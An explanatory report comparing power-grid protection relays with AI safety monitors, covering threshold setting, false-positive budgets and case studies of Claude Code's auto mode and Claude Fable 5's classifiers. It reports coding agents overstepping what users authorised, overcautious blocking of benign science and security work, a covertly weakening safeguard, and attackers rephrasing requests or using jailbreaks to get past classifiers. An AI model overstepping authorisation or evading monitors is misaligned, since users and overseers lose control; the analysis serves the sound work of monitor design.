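# Balancing failure to trip against spurious tripping in AI safety monitors and circuit breakers

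## Background: protective devices and their two kinds of failure

A protective device monitors a system and stops it, or cuts off part of it, when its readings indicate danger. Examples include household fuses and the relays that guard high-voltage power lines. AI developers now place comparable devices around their models to block a dangerous reply or halt an agent that has begun to do damage. In both settings, the protective action is called a trip.

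Such a device can fail to act in time when a real danger occurs, which is a failure to trip, or it can act when there is nothing it was meant to stop, which is a spurious trip. Power engineers have standard terms for these failures and publish yearly counts of them. Both the terms and the practice of counting failures can be adapted to AI.

### From sensor to breaker

Every protective device has at least a sensor, a decision rule and an actuator. On a transmission line, the sensor is a current transformer, which gives the relay a scaled-down copy of the line current. The largest faults can badly distort this copy. The relay applies the decision rule. A modern relay samples the current and voltage, perhaps sixteen times per cycle of the alternating current, filters out the noise, and compares the result with settings an engineer has entered. If the values fall in the tripping region, the relay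 closes a contact, current flows through a coil in the circuit breaker, and the breaker opens the line.

A fault on a power line continues until the relay has detected it and the breaker has interrupted the current. *Maximizing Line Protection Reliability, Speed, and Sensitivity* (Altuve, Zimmerman and Tziouvaras, 2016) describes relay elements that reach a decision in less than one cycle, which is a sixtieth of a second on the North American grid. A conventional output contact adds four to six milliseconds. Any delay in the communication channel between the two ends of the line adds to the total, as does the time the breaker needs to interrupt the current.

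An output classifier forms the same kind of chain. It is a separate model that scores whether an AI model's output, and often the user's request, is allowed. The text takes the place of the measured current. The decision rule trips the classifier when the score exceeds a threshold. The actuator is ordinary serving software, which stops the reply and withholds the rest. Even an accurate score comes too late if that software has already shown the user the dangerous text.

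### Dependability and security

Protection engineers call the two corresponding qualities dependability and security. Basler Electric's *Reliability Considerations of Multifunction Protection* defines dependability as the measure of confidence that a relay will operate when expected to, and security as the measure of confidence that it will not operate when not expected to. Engineers use "reliability" to mean both together. "Security" in this sense is unrelated to hackers, which could cause confusion in a discussion of AI, but the usage is well established among engineers.

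Costello, in *Fly Safe and Level*, a white paper for the relay manufacturer SEL, states that maximum dependability and maximum security are not possible together. A relay that trips constantly never misses a fault, and one with its trip wire cut never causes a needless outage, but both are useless. Real detectors fall between these extremes because the readings from dangerous and harmless events overlap. A heavily loaded line can resemble a line with a distant fault, and a chemistry student's question can resemble a poisoner's. Wherever the threshold is set within the overlap, the detector will misclassify some events, and moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

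Speed is also part of this trade-off. Altuve and colleagues explain that a relay's digital filter works on a window of recent samples. A longer window delays the trip but gives a steadier estimate, which reduces "transient overreach", in which the relay briefly places a fault inside its zone when the fault is beyond it. One design they describe runs a half-cycle filter alongside a full-cycle one and shortens the reach of the faster element to compensate for its greater overreach. The relay then clears nearby faults quickly and uses the slower calculation for those near the zone boundary.

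That design also shows that Costello's statement holds only for a given detector with given information. A better sensor, or a second measurement that separates the overlapping cases, can improve both dependability and security, and much of relay engineering is a search for such improvements. Once the detector has been chosen, though, someone has to decide whether to favour dependability or security.

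Engineers often choose which failure to risk through the logic of a scheme rather than a numerical setting. Basler Electric gives the example of directional comparison blocking. A relay at one end of a line detects a fault ahead of it, in a zone that extends past the far end, and trips unless the relay at the far end sends a blocking signal. Because the relay trips when no signal arrives, the scheme rarely misses a fault on its own line, but it sometimes disconnects more of the network than the fault required. An AI service faces much the same choice between holding back a reply until a classifier clears it and releasing the reply unless the classifier flags it.

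Altuve and colleagues report that protection engineers are biased towards dependability because the grid has redundancy. If one line drops out needlessly, others usually carry the load. They add that this is changing as power systems run closer to their limits. The argument applies to AI only where a wrongly blocked user or wrongly stopped agent has another way to get the work done.

### Where detection rates fall short

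In machine learning terms, dependability roughly corresponds to the detection rate, the share of dangerous cases that a monitor flags. Security roughly corresponds to one minus the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. These comparisons are a reasonable start, but they leave out several things.

Most obviously, a detection rate describes only how the decision rule performs on a set of test cases, while dependability also covers the sensor, the actuator and the time the whole sequence takes. Dependability also falls to zero whenever the monitor is out of service. ReliabilityFirst oversees grid reliability in part of the eastern United States. Its *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes a generator that failed to trip during a fault in 2024 because of an "as-left personnel error", a category that covers mistakes such as test switches left open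 after maintenance, wiring errors, and settings loaded into the wrong relay. No benchmark of the relay's algorithm would have revealed such an error.

The two failures also accumulate differently. Altuve and colleagues measure dependability by unavailability, the fraction of time for which a device cannot do its job. This is approximately

U ≈ λ × MTTR,

where λ is the rate at which the device fails and MTTR is the mean time to repair it. A relay that fails once in a hundred years and is back in service two days later is unavailable for about half an hour a year. If nobody notices the failure for a year, its unavailability rises to about 1%. For security they use the failure rate alone, since an undesired trip typically happens at the instant a component breaks. They also point out that nearly any relay failure could cause a failure to trip, while only some cause an undesired one.

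Failures to trip are naturally counted per real danger, and spurious trips per hour of operation or, for an AI service, per request. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, a hundred of them dangerous, and its classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day it misses five dangerous requests and stops about ten thousand harmless ones. An operator can't tell much from either percentage without knowing the volume of traffic and the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are really dangerous.

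### How often grid protection misoperates

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, collects reports of what it calls misoperations. Sticht (2021), in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS*, a study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reproduces NERC's definition. It has three main categories, each divided according to whether an electrical fault was present:

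- A failure to trip is a failure to operate for a condition the protection was designed for.
- A slow trip is one so late that the protection of some other piece of equipment operated as well.
- An unnecessary trip is an operation for a fault on other equipment, or for no fault at all.

In this report, spurious trips include those NERC classifies as unnecessary, and failures to trip include those it classifies as slow, because the device did not act in time.

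NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives these totals. The rates follow by division.

| Year | Protection system operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) puts the Texas misoperation rate at 6.0% for 2025, up from 4.6% in 2024. In the western grid, WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* shows 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3%.

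Most of these events are spurious trips. In the NERC data for 2016 to 2020, Sticht found that unnecessary trips made up 95.5% of misoperations, failures to trip 3.1% and slow trips 1.4%. NERC's *MIDAS In Depth Training* (2021) includes correct operations, unintended operations and failures to operate in the count of operations, but leaves out the hours in which a relay correctly did nothing. The percentages therefore don't show that relays are thirty times worse at avoiding unnecessary trips than at tripping when needed.

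A rough calculation shows how much the denominator matters. If Sticht's split still held in 2024, about 1,036 of that year's misoperations were spurious trips and 49 were failures to trip or slow trips. Excluding the spurious trips, protection had to act about 18,300 times, and it failed or acted late in about one in 375 of those cases. At least 55% of all misoperations in Sticht's data were unnecessary trips on lines. Spread over the roughly 30,000 transmission circuits that NERC counted in 2024, that is about one spurious trip per circuit every fifty years. These estimates rely on an old split, and NERC logs repeated misoperations of the same protection system within 24 hours as a single event, but they still describe the grid's protection better than the overall misoperation rate of 5.6%.

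Relays are most likely to trip wrongly when there is a real fault nearby, so even "per hour" is not quite the right unit for spurious trips. More than half of all the misoperations that Sticht analysed were unnecessary trips during a fault on other equipment. Losing another line is also most dangerous to the grid at such times.

The misoperation rate can also rise because there are fewer real faults for the protection to clear. In the region of the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, it rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024. Misoperations increased from 145 to 191, but NERC also points to a fall in total operations, which it attributes to factors such as more favourable weather and better trimming of vegetation.

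Counts of misoperations are a poor measure of harm, and NERC now also scores each one for its likely impact, up to 1.0. The generator that failed to trip in ReliabilityFirst's area scored 0.94, because the failure could have damaged the machine. The highest score in the west in five years, 0.87, went to a slow trip, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). The rare failures to trip, or to trip in time, are therefore prominent among the worst misoperations. Spurious trips can be disastrous too. Sticht recounts that the blackout of November 1965, which left about 30 million people without power, began when a relay with a faulty setting tripped a 230-kilovolt line.

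Faulty settings, meaning errors in how people configured the device's decision rule, remain the leading cause of misoperations, ahead of hardware failures. They accounted for 23% of misoperations in Sticht's data, compared with 19% for relay failures, and for 41% in the western grid in 2024.

No comparable public record appears to exist for AI monitors. Developers publish false positive rates and the results of attempts to break particular classifiers, but each chooses its own test cases, definitions and time of publication. Grid owners in the United States, by contrast, must report misoperations every quarter in NERC's categories, and a mandatory standard requires them to find the cause and either correct it or explain why they will not. Even under the same reporting rules, a dangerous answer that a classifier misses may leave no trace that anyone ever examines, whereas an electrical fault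 that a relay misses continues until another device clears it, so somebody finds out.

### The devices around AI models

"Monitor" here means any automated system that watches an AI model's inputs, outputs, internal activity or actions for signs of danger. The output classifier described above is the most familiar kind. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of the text. Since the model computes those numbers anyway, a probe can require very little extra computation.

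Transcript monitors check agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by issuing commands and using other software. The monitor, often a language model itself, reads the record of what the agent wrote and did and scores it for signs of misconduct. A monitor that reads the record an hour later can support an investigation, but it cannot prevent harm such as the deletion of a database.

A tripwire is a predefined condition that sets off a fixed response and does not require a score. For example, the system alerts an engineer if an agent opens a decoy password file. A tripwire that stops an agent, a model or a whole service is a shutdown trigger.

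People in AI also use "circuit breaker" loosely for any of these automatic stops, and "circuit breakers" is the name of a training method that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2024. The method redirects a model's internal representations when they turn towards harmful output, so that the model's answer breaks down and no separate device has to trip. Later work found that models trained this way could still be made to produce harmful output by human attackers who spread a request over several turns of conversation, and by attacks that directly manipulate the numerical form of the model's input.

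## Where to set the trip threshold

The best threshold for an AI monitor depends on how much harm a spurious trip and a failure to trip would each do, and on what fraction of the cases it checks are dangerous.

### The cost rule

Suppose that, given everything a monitor has measured, the probability that a case is dangerous is p. Let Cs be the cost of a spurious trip and Cf the cost of a failure to trip. Tripping is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cs. Letting the case through is a mistake only if the case is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × Cf. Tripping is the cheaper action when (1 − p) × Cs is less than p × Cf, which rearranges to

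p > Cs / (Cs + Cf).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form in which correct decisions can have costs too. Cs is then the extra cost of stopping a harmless case rather than letting it through, and Cf is the extra cost of letting a dangerous case through rather than stopping it. If a blocked user could find the same dangerous instructions elsewhere within the hour, most of the harm would happen either way and should not be counted in Cf.

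Take Cs = 1 and Cf = 10,000. The threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, so the monitor should trip even on a case that is 99.9% likely to be harmless. This sounds like a recipe for stopping nearly everything, but when danger is rare, most cases fall well below even that threshold. At a base rate of one in a million, the odds of danger before the monitor has looked at a case are 1 to 999,999. To bring them up to 1 to 10,000, the evidence has to be about 100 times likelier under danger than under normal use. Statisticians call that factor the likelihood ratio. For a base rate b, the monitor should trip when

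likelihood ratio > (Cs / Cf) × (1 − b) / b.

With the same costs and a base rate of one in 10,000, the required ratio falls to about 1, and even slight evidence of danger justifies a trip. At one in 1,000, the monitor should stop everything except cases that look at least ten times more typical of normal use than of danger. Nobody can therefore set the threshold without information about the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the same point about scientists who adjust their standards of evidence to the costs of error.

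The base rate also affects how to read a score. Developers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a very different mix from real traffic. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. Under this formula, a score of 0.99 from a classifier trained on balanced data corresponds to a probability of about one in 10,000 when the real base rate is one in a million. That is almost exactly the threshold in the example above. The conversion assumes that harmful and harmless cases each look the way they did in training and that only their proportions have changed.

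When the consequences of a mistake differ from case to case, the threshold should too. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank loses $20 when it refuses an honest card payment, gains $20 when it refuses a fraudulent one, earns 2% on an honest payment it approves and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. Similarly, a monitor should require much less evidence to stop an agent from deleting a production database than from deleting a scratch file.

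All of this requires real probabilities, and a score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested models built to return such a score instead of text, along with other classifiers. They treated the scores as probabilities and set thresholds meant to keep the share of allowed inputs that were dangerous below a chosen limit. The true share exceeded the limit in roughly half of the settings. For one model, Jev, the average gap between scores and observed frequencies ranged from about 3 percentage points on one moderation dataset to 29 on a document-ranking task.

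### The ROC curve and the false positive budget

An operator without trustworthy probabilities can still run the monitor on labelled examples and measure its detection rate and false positive rate at every possible threshold. Plotting one rate against the other gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025), the plot emerged from post-war research on radar signals and then spread to psychology.

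A threshold so high that nothing trips sits at the bottom left of the plot, with no detections and no false positives. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs towards the top right, where everything trips. A monitor that trips at random lies on the diagonal between those corners. The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio there, which connects the curve to the cost rule. In the example above, the operator should keep lowering the threshold until the slope falls to 100, where raising the false positive rate by another 0.01 percentage points raises the detection rate by only one percentage point.

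In the Neyman–Pearson approach, the operator sets a maximum false positive rate, say 0.1%, and detects as much as possible within that limit, without having to quantify how bad each type of error is. For a single score, this means choosing the lowest threshold that stays within the limit, but setting several thresholds together requires a search.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes such a search, which let the system refuse at most 4% of a set of harmless prompts. The system answered 14.5% of the unsafe prompts in the same test with one threshold on the user's request, and 12.5% with two thresholds on the request and a third for reviewing selected answers. The three-threshold version required reviewing 3% of all requests. On data held back from the tuning, the refusal rate exceeded the 4% limit.

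Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, warn that an error rate tuned to sit at the limit on a sample has a good chance of exceeding it in the whole population. A careful operator therefore tunes to a rate below the real limit. Feng and colleagues apply their limit to how often the classifier misses the rare class, then minimise false alarms. This approach suits dangers where even one instance is intolerable, but it does not limit how many harmless users the monitor stops.

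Changing a monitor's threshold trades misses against false positives, while a better model or more information can reduce both. If a developer announces a lower miss rate without the matching false positive rate, readers can't tell whether the monitor improved or only its threshold changed.

### What a low base rate does to the count of trips

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful exchanges and has a false positive rate of 0.05%. On an average day, it stops 9 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about one trip in 560 is justified, even though the monitor classifies about 99.95% of exchanges correctly.

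If the monitor caught all ten harmful exchanges, the justified share of trips would rise only from 0.18% to 0.20%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise the share to 1.8%. Axelsson (1999) reached a similar conclusion in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, finding that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

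Still, 5,000 spurious trips a day may be acceptable for 9 real ones. If a failure to trip does 10,000 times as much harm as a spurious trip, the monitor prevents 90,000 units of harm a day and causes 5,000. Lowering the threshold to catch the tenth harmful exchange would also be worthwhile if it added fewer than 10,000 spurious trips. But the harm from a spurious trip depends heavily on what the trip does. Five thousand brief refusals spread over a large user base are tolerable, but a team that had to investigate 5,000 alarms a day would soon stop investigating them properly.

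### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published both error rates for a monitor in wide use. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, gives a one-word verdict. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again, reasoning before it decides.

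Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False positives, real traffic | Misses, real overstepping | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

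The cost rule can help decide whether the second stage is worth having. That stage prevents 8.1 spurious trips per hundred harmless actions but adds about 10 misses per hundred dangerous ones. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a spurious trip, the second stage is worth having only when fewer than about one action in 13,000 is dangerous. With the miss rates for data leaks, the break-even point is about one in 4,800. Anthropic's post contains no estimate of how often actions are dangerous, so an outsider cannot tell whether the rate in auto mode is above or below these figures.

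How much worse a failure to trip is than a spurious trip is also uncertain. After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. If that takes a minute, a loss 10,000 times as large is about a month of an engineer's working time, which the loss from a deleted production database could easily exceed. That seems to favour using the first stage alone. But spurious blocks do more harm when they are frequent, because three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring in the user or, when no user is present, end the process. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, a session would reach twenty spurious blocks after about 235 actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%.

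The choice of threshold also depends on how well human review, the alternative to auto mode, works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The real gap may be smaller, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than real users. It is still too large to assume that auto mode replaces attentive human review.

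Independent researchers found much higher error rates on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as clearing out old files without saying clearly which ones. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because the classifier never checked edits to files inside the project, which the agent could use to do the same damage. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

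Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested a later version on the same set of tasks. Claude Code's checker blocked 11 of 24 unauthorised actions and 19 of 52 authorised ones. The difference between these rates could easily be due to chance, which puts the checker close to the diagonal of the ROC plot. The checkers in two rival agents were no better at distinguishing authorised from unauthorised actions.

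As the first of two remedies, Yang and colleagues sent the same requests to a stronger model, which refused to give a verdict on all 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, however, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. The stronger model made the checker block more often without making it better at distinguishing which actions to block.

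The other remedy was to add a sentence to the user's request stating which objects the agent could change. Misses fell from 67% to 8% and wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%. Of the 143 unauthorised actions across all three agents, 132 broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or in the output of the agent's tools, so no threshold could have reliably separated them from authorised actions. Yang and colleagues wrote the added sentences from the answer key, and a real user's instructions would be less complete. Even so, asking users to state the limits of a task seems likely to help more than adjusting the threshold further.

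### Objections to the cost rule

Setting a Neyman–Pearson budget implicitly weighs missed harms against spurious trips, although Feng and colleagues count the fact that assigning costs to errors can be "difficult or immoral" as a reason to prefer such a budget. If the operator of the hypothetical service could catch the tenth harmful exchange by accepting 20,000 more spurious trips a day, and declines, it has judged that catching that exchange is worth less than avoiding those trips. An operator could avoid making such a judgment only by treating a missed harm as infinitely bad, and its monitor would then have to stop everything.

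The objection is still right about uncertainty. When danger is rare, the cost rule depends almost entirely on the product of the base rate and Cf, and both are guesses for a catastrophe that has never happened. If that product is wrong by a factor of 100, the required likelihood ratio in the earlier example could be 1 or 10,000 instead of 100. The rule can't give a single credible threshold in such a case. It is more useful for working out the trade-off that a proposed budget implies, so that people can argue about whether it is acceptable.

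A monitor with a low average false positive rate can still stop some people constantly. Suppose that toxicologists account for 1% of the exchanges in the hypothetical service but 4,000 of its 5,000 daily spurious trips. Their false positive rate is 4%, while everyone else's is about 0.01%. The rate also varies by kind of work in Claude Code, where 0.4% of actions were wrongly blocked in Anthropic's traffic and about a third in the ambiguous tasks. Long tasks are also more likely to be interrupted. If each action has an independent 0.4% chance of a spurious block, a session of 26 actions has a 10% chance of at least one, and a session of 200 actions has a 55% chance.

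The remedy is to measure and limit the false positive rate for each group or type of task. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies this idea to each field of an agent's action, such as the fields in an invoice payment, so that good results on some fields cannot hide bad results on others. However, each group needs enough labelled examples, and a looser threshold for toxicologists gives attackers a reason to pose as toxicologists. The approach makes most sense where the operator can verify who the user is.

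The most serious difficulty is that attackers respond to the threshold. Suppose ten attackers a day each rephrase a request until it gets through, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. Each attacker will need ten attempts on average, so the service will receive about 100 harmful exchanges a day and stop about 90 of them. Its detection rate is still 90%, but every attacker gets through. Under the cost rule, this tenfold rise in the base rate would justify a lower threshold, but limiting repeated trips from the same account would help more. Auto mode's limit on blocks per session works this way.

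Elkan's correction for a new base rate does not cover attackers who change what danger looks like to the monitor. In an experiment in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier that sorted prompts into one safe and thirteen risky categories correctly classified 79% of plain prompts and 59% of prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. An operator should therefore choose the threshold on a curve measured with attacks designed to beat that particular monitor, and measure the curve again as attacks improve. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode in a similar way. Anthropic used Apollo's successful attacks to improve the classifier, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not report how the false positive rate changed, so part of the improvement may have come from trading more false positives for fewer misses.

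### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control is a method of choosing a threshold that keeps the average error on future cases below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that it works for any model, however poor its scores, provided the error never rises as the setting becomes more conservative. Misses meet this condition because lowering a monitor's threshold never turns a caught case into a missed one.

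To limit the miss rate to α, the operator collects n dangerous examples that played no part in training and scores them. It then picks the highest threshold for which

(number missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen case as a miss. With the 52 real cases from auto mode's test set and a limit of 10%, the threshold could miss at most four. Even if the classifier caught all 52, no threshold could support a limit below 1/53, or about 1.9%. Guaranteeing a limit of 1% requires at least 99 dangerous examples with no misses, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999.

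The guarantee covers the average over many possible sets of examples, so the error at a particular threshold can still exceed the limit. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method on medical images with a limit of 10%, the error averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points.

An operator who wants more assurance about the one threshold it will use can use a related method, Learn Then Test. This method accepts a threshold only if it would be unlikely to produce so few errors when its true error rate was above the limit. In Messoudi and Mansar's experiments, the measured risk exceeded the limit in 7.8% of settings with this method, compared with about half when they took the threshold directly from the scores. The risk they limited was the share of dangerous cases among those the system let through, and 44% to 67% of the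 cases in their datasets were positive. Where only one case in a million is dangerous, a system that let everything through would meet almost any such limit, so an operator facing rare dangers should limit the miss rate instead.

Both methods assume that future cases will resemble the examples. Conformal risk control formally requires exchangeability, meaning that the examples and the next case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound how far the guarantee weakens when exchangeability fails, but with 1,000 examples, a shift that changes no event's probability by more than one percentage point can already make the bound useless. They also show how to correct for a known shift by giving more weight to examples that resemble the new cases, but a new kind of attack has no such examples.

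Experiments confirm that the condition matters. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applied the method to language models that extracted information and answered questions. When a threshold chosen on one dataset was used on another, the error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. These were hard cases, since the models' unfiltered error rate was already above the target. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) presented the test data in 16 deliberately unfavourable orders. Conformal risk control broke its limit in 4 of them, and a fixed threshold did so in 14. But in 9 of the 16, conformal risk control was useless because it withheld every answer.

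For AI monitors, the assumption is much safer for false positives than for misses. Harmless traffic is plentiful, and most harmless users aren't trying to fool the monitor. An operator could take 10,000 recent exchanges, nearly all of them harmless, and set the threshold so that no more than four trip, which would support a false positive limit of 0.05% until usage changes. Real misses are far harder to collect. In the hypothetical service, one in every 10 million exchanges is harmful and gets past the monitor, so a team that reviewed 10,000 random exchanges every day would find one about every three years. Dangerous examples therefore have to come mostly from testers, and a guarantee based on them applies to real attackers only to the extent that the attackers behave like the testers.

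## Safety margins: Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers around its model Claude Fable 5 to trip too often, then publicly retuned them over the next five months. It released the model on June 9, 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only a few vetted partners could use. When Fable 5's classifiers detect work in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

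### What the margin contains

Much cybersecurity work is "dual use", meaning that it serves attackers and defenders alike. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
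| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, patching, log analysis | Allow, though the margin causes some blocks |

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. It covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to avoid a block.

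The cost rule favours a low threshold when misses do serious harm. A margin also helps against people who disguise their requests. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and the dangerous ones score 70 or more. With the threshold at 70, a user who finds a phrasing that lowers scores by 15 points can get answers to dangerous requests that would have scored up to 85. With the threshold at 50, the same trick works only on requests that would have scored between 50 and 65, which are probably harmless. The user would need to lower scores by more than 20 points to get an answer to a dangerous request.

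Anthropic makes this argument about "jailbreaks", techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Many unlock one narrow behaviour, and Anthropic expects some to reach into the margin without reaching the harmful requests beyond it. The margin offers little protection against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The argument also depends on scores rising with danger. If a dangerous request looks like ordinary debugging, the margin would have to cover ordinary debugging to catch it.

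The contents of the margin can change even if nobody retunes the classifier. Anthropic considers finding a vulnerability high-risk while other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk once they can. As those models improve, an unchanged classifier will block more work that Anthropic considers low-risk.

### Where the blocks fell at launch

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards tripped in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough, so as a safety margin it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

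The stops behind the 5% average were very unevenly distributed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that the classifiers stopped and once with every stop counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scores were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved the model from second place to 94th. The gap implies that the classifiers stopped at least about 38% of the GPQA Diamond questions, since Opus 4.8 answered about that share correctly in Fable 5's place.

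Rates on other tests fell between these extremes. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, most of them science questions. The safeguards stopped about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on long tasks.

These trips were spurious because exam questions pose no danger that Anthropic meant to stop. Most were probably not classifier errors, since the safeguards diverted most of biology and chemistry, as Anthropic had designed them to. Moving a threshold would have done little for a chemistry student as long as the rule covered most of chemistry.

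### The hidden safeguard

Another safeguard at Fable 5's launch detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, and weakened the model's answers without telling the user. Anthropic described it in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, the document in which the company reports its safety tests (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

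Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, and the user would be told each time.

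*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's engineering reason for the secrecy. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which allowed Anthropic to launch quickly "with very few false positives". The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. An attacker who sees a block knows that the attempt has failed and can rephrase it. Without that signal, the attacker has much less information to work with, and the developer needs a smaller safety margin.

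But secrecy makes each spurious trip worse. A user who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may rely on it, while a visible refusal would let them complain or use another model. Users also can't report false positives they never notice, so only the developer can count them. And the protection secrecy provides may not last, because a determined attacker can compare the answers with those of another model. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Some people will probably have to accept a wider margin to know when a safeguard has tripped.

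Making the safeguard visible did not resolve every objection. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else's research, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. Changing the threshold would not resolve these objections, because they concern the safeguard's purpose.

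### Suspension and return

On June 12, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

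Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and two competitors' models, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked as a precaution.

If so, the margin worked as intended, but the government still acted. Outsiders could see that the classifiers had let through something they were supposed to stop, but had little way to judge how far it was from real danger. Anthropic published its four categories only after the model's return. It also had an obvious interest in finding the bypass minor, and its comparison covers what Amazon's researchers obtained, which may not be the most the technique could have produced. Outsiders can at least repeat the comparison, because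 the weaker models are widely available.

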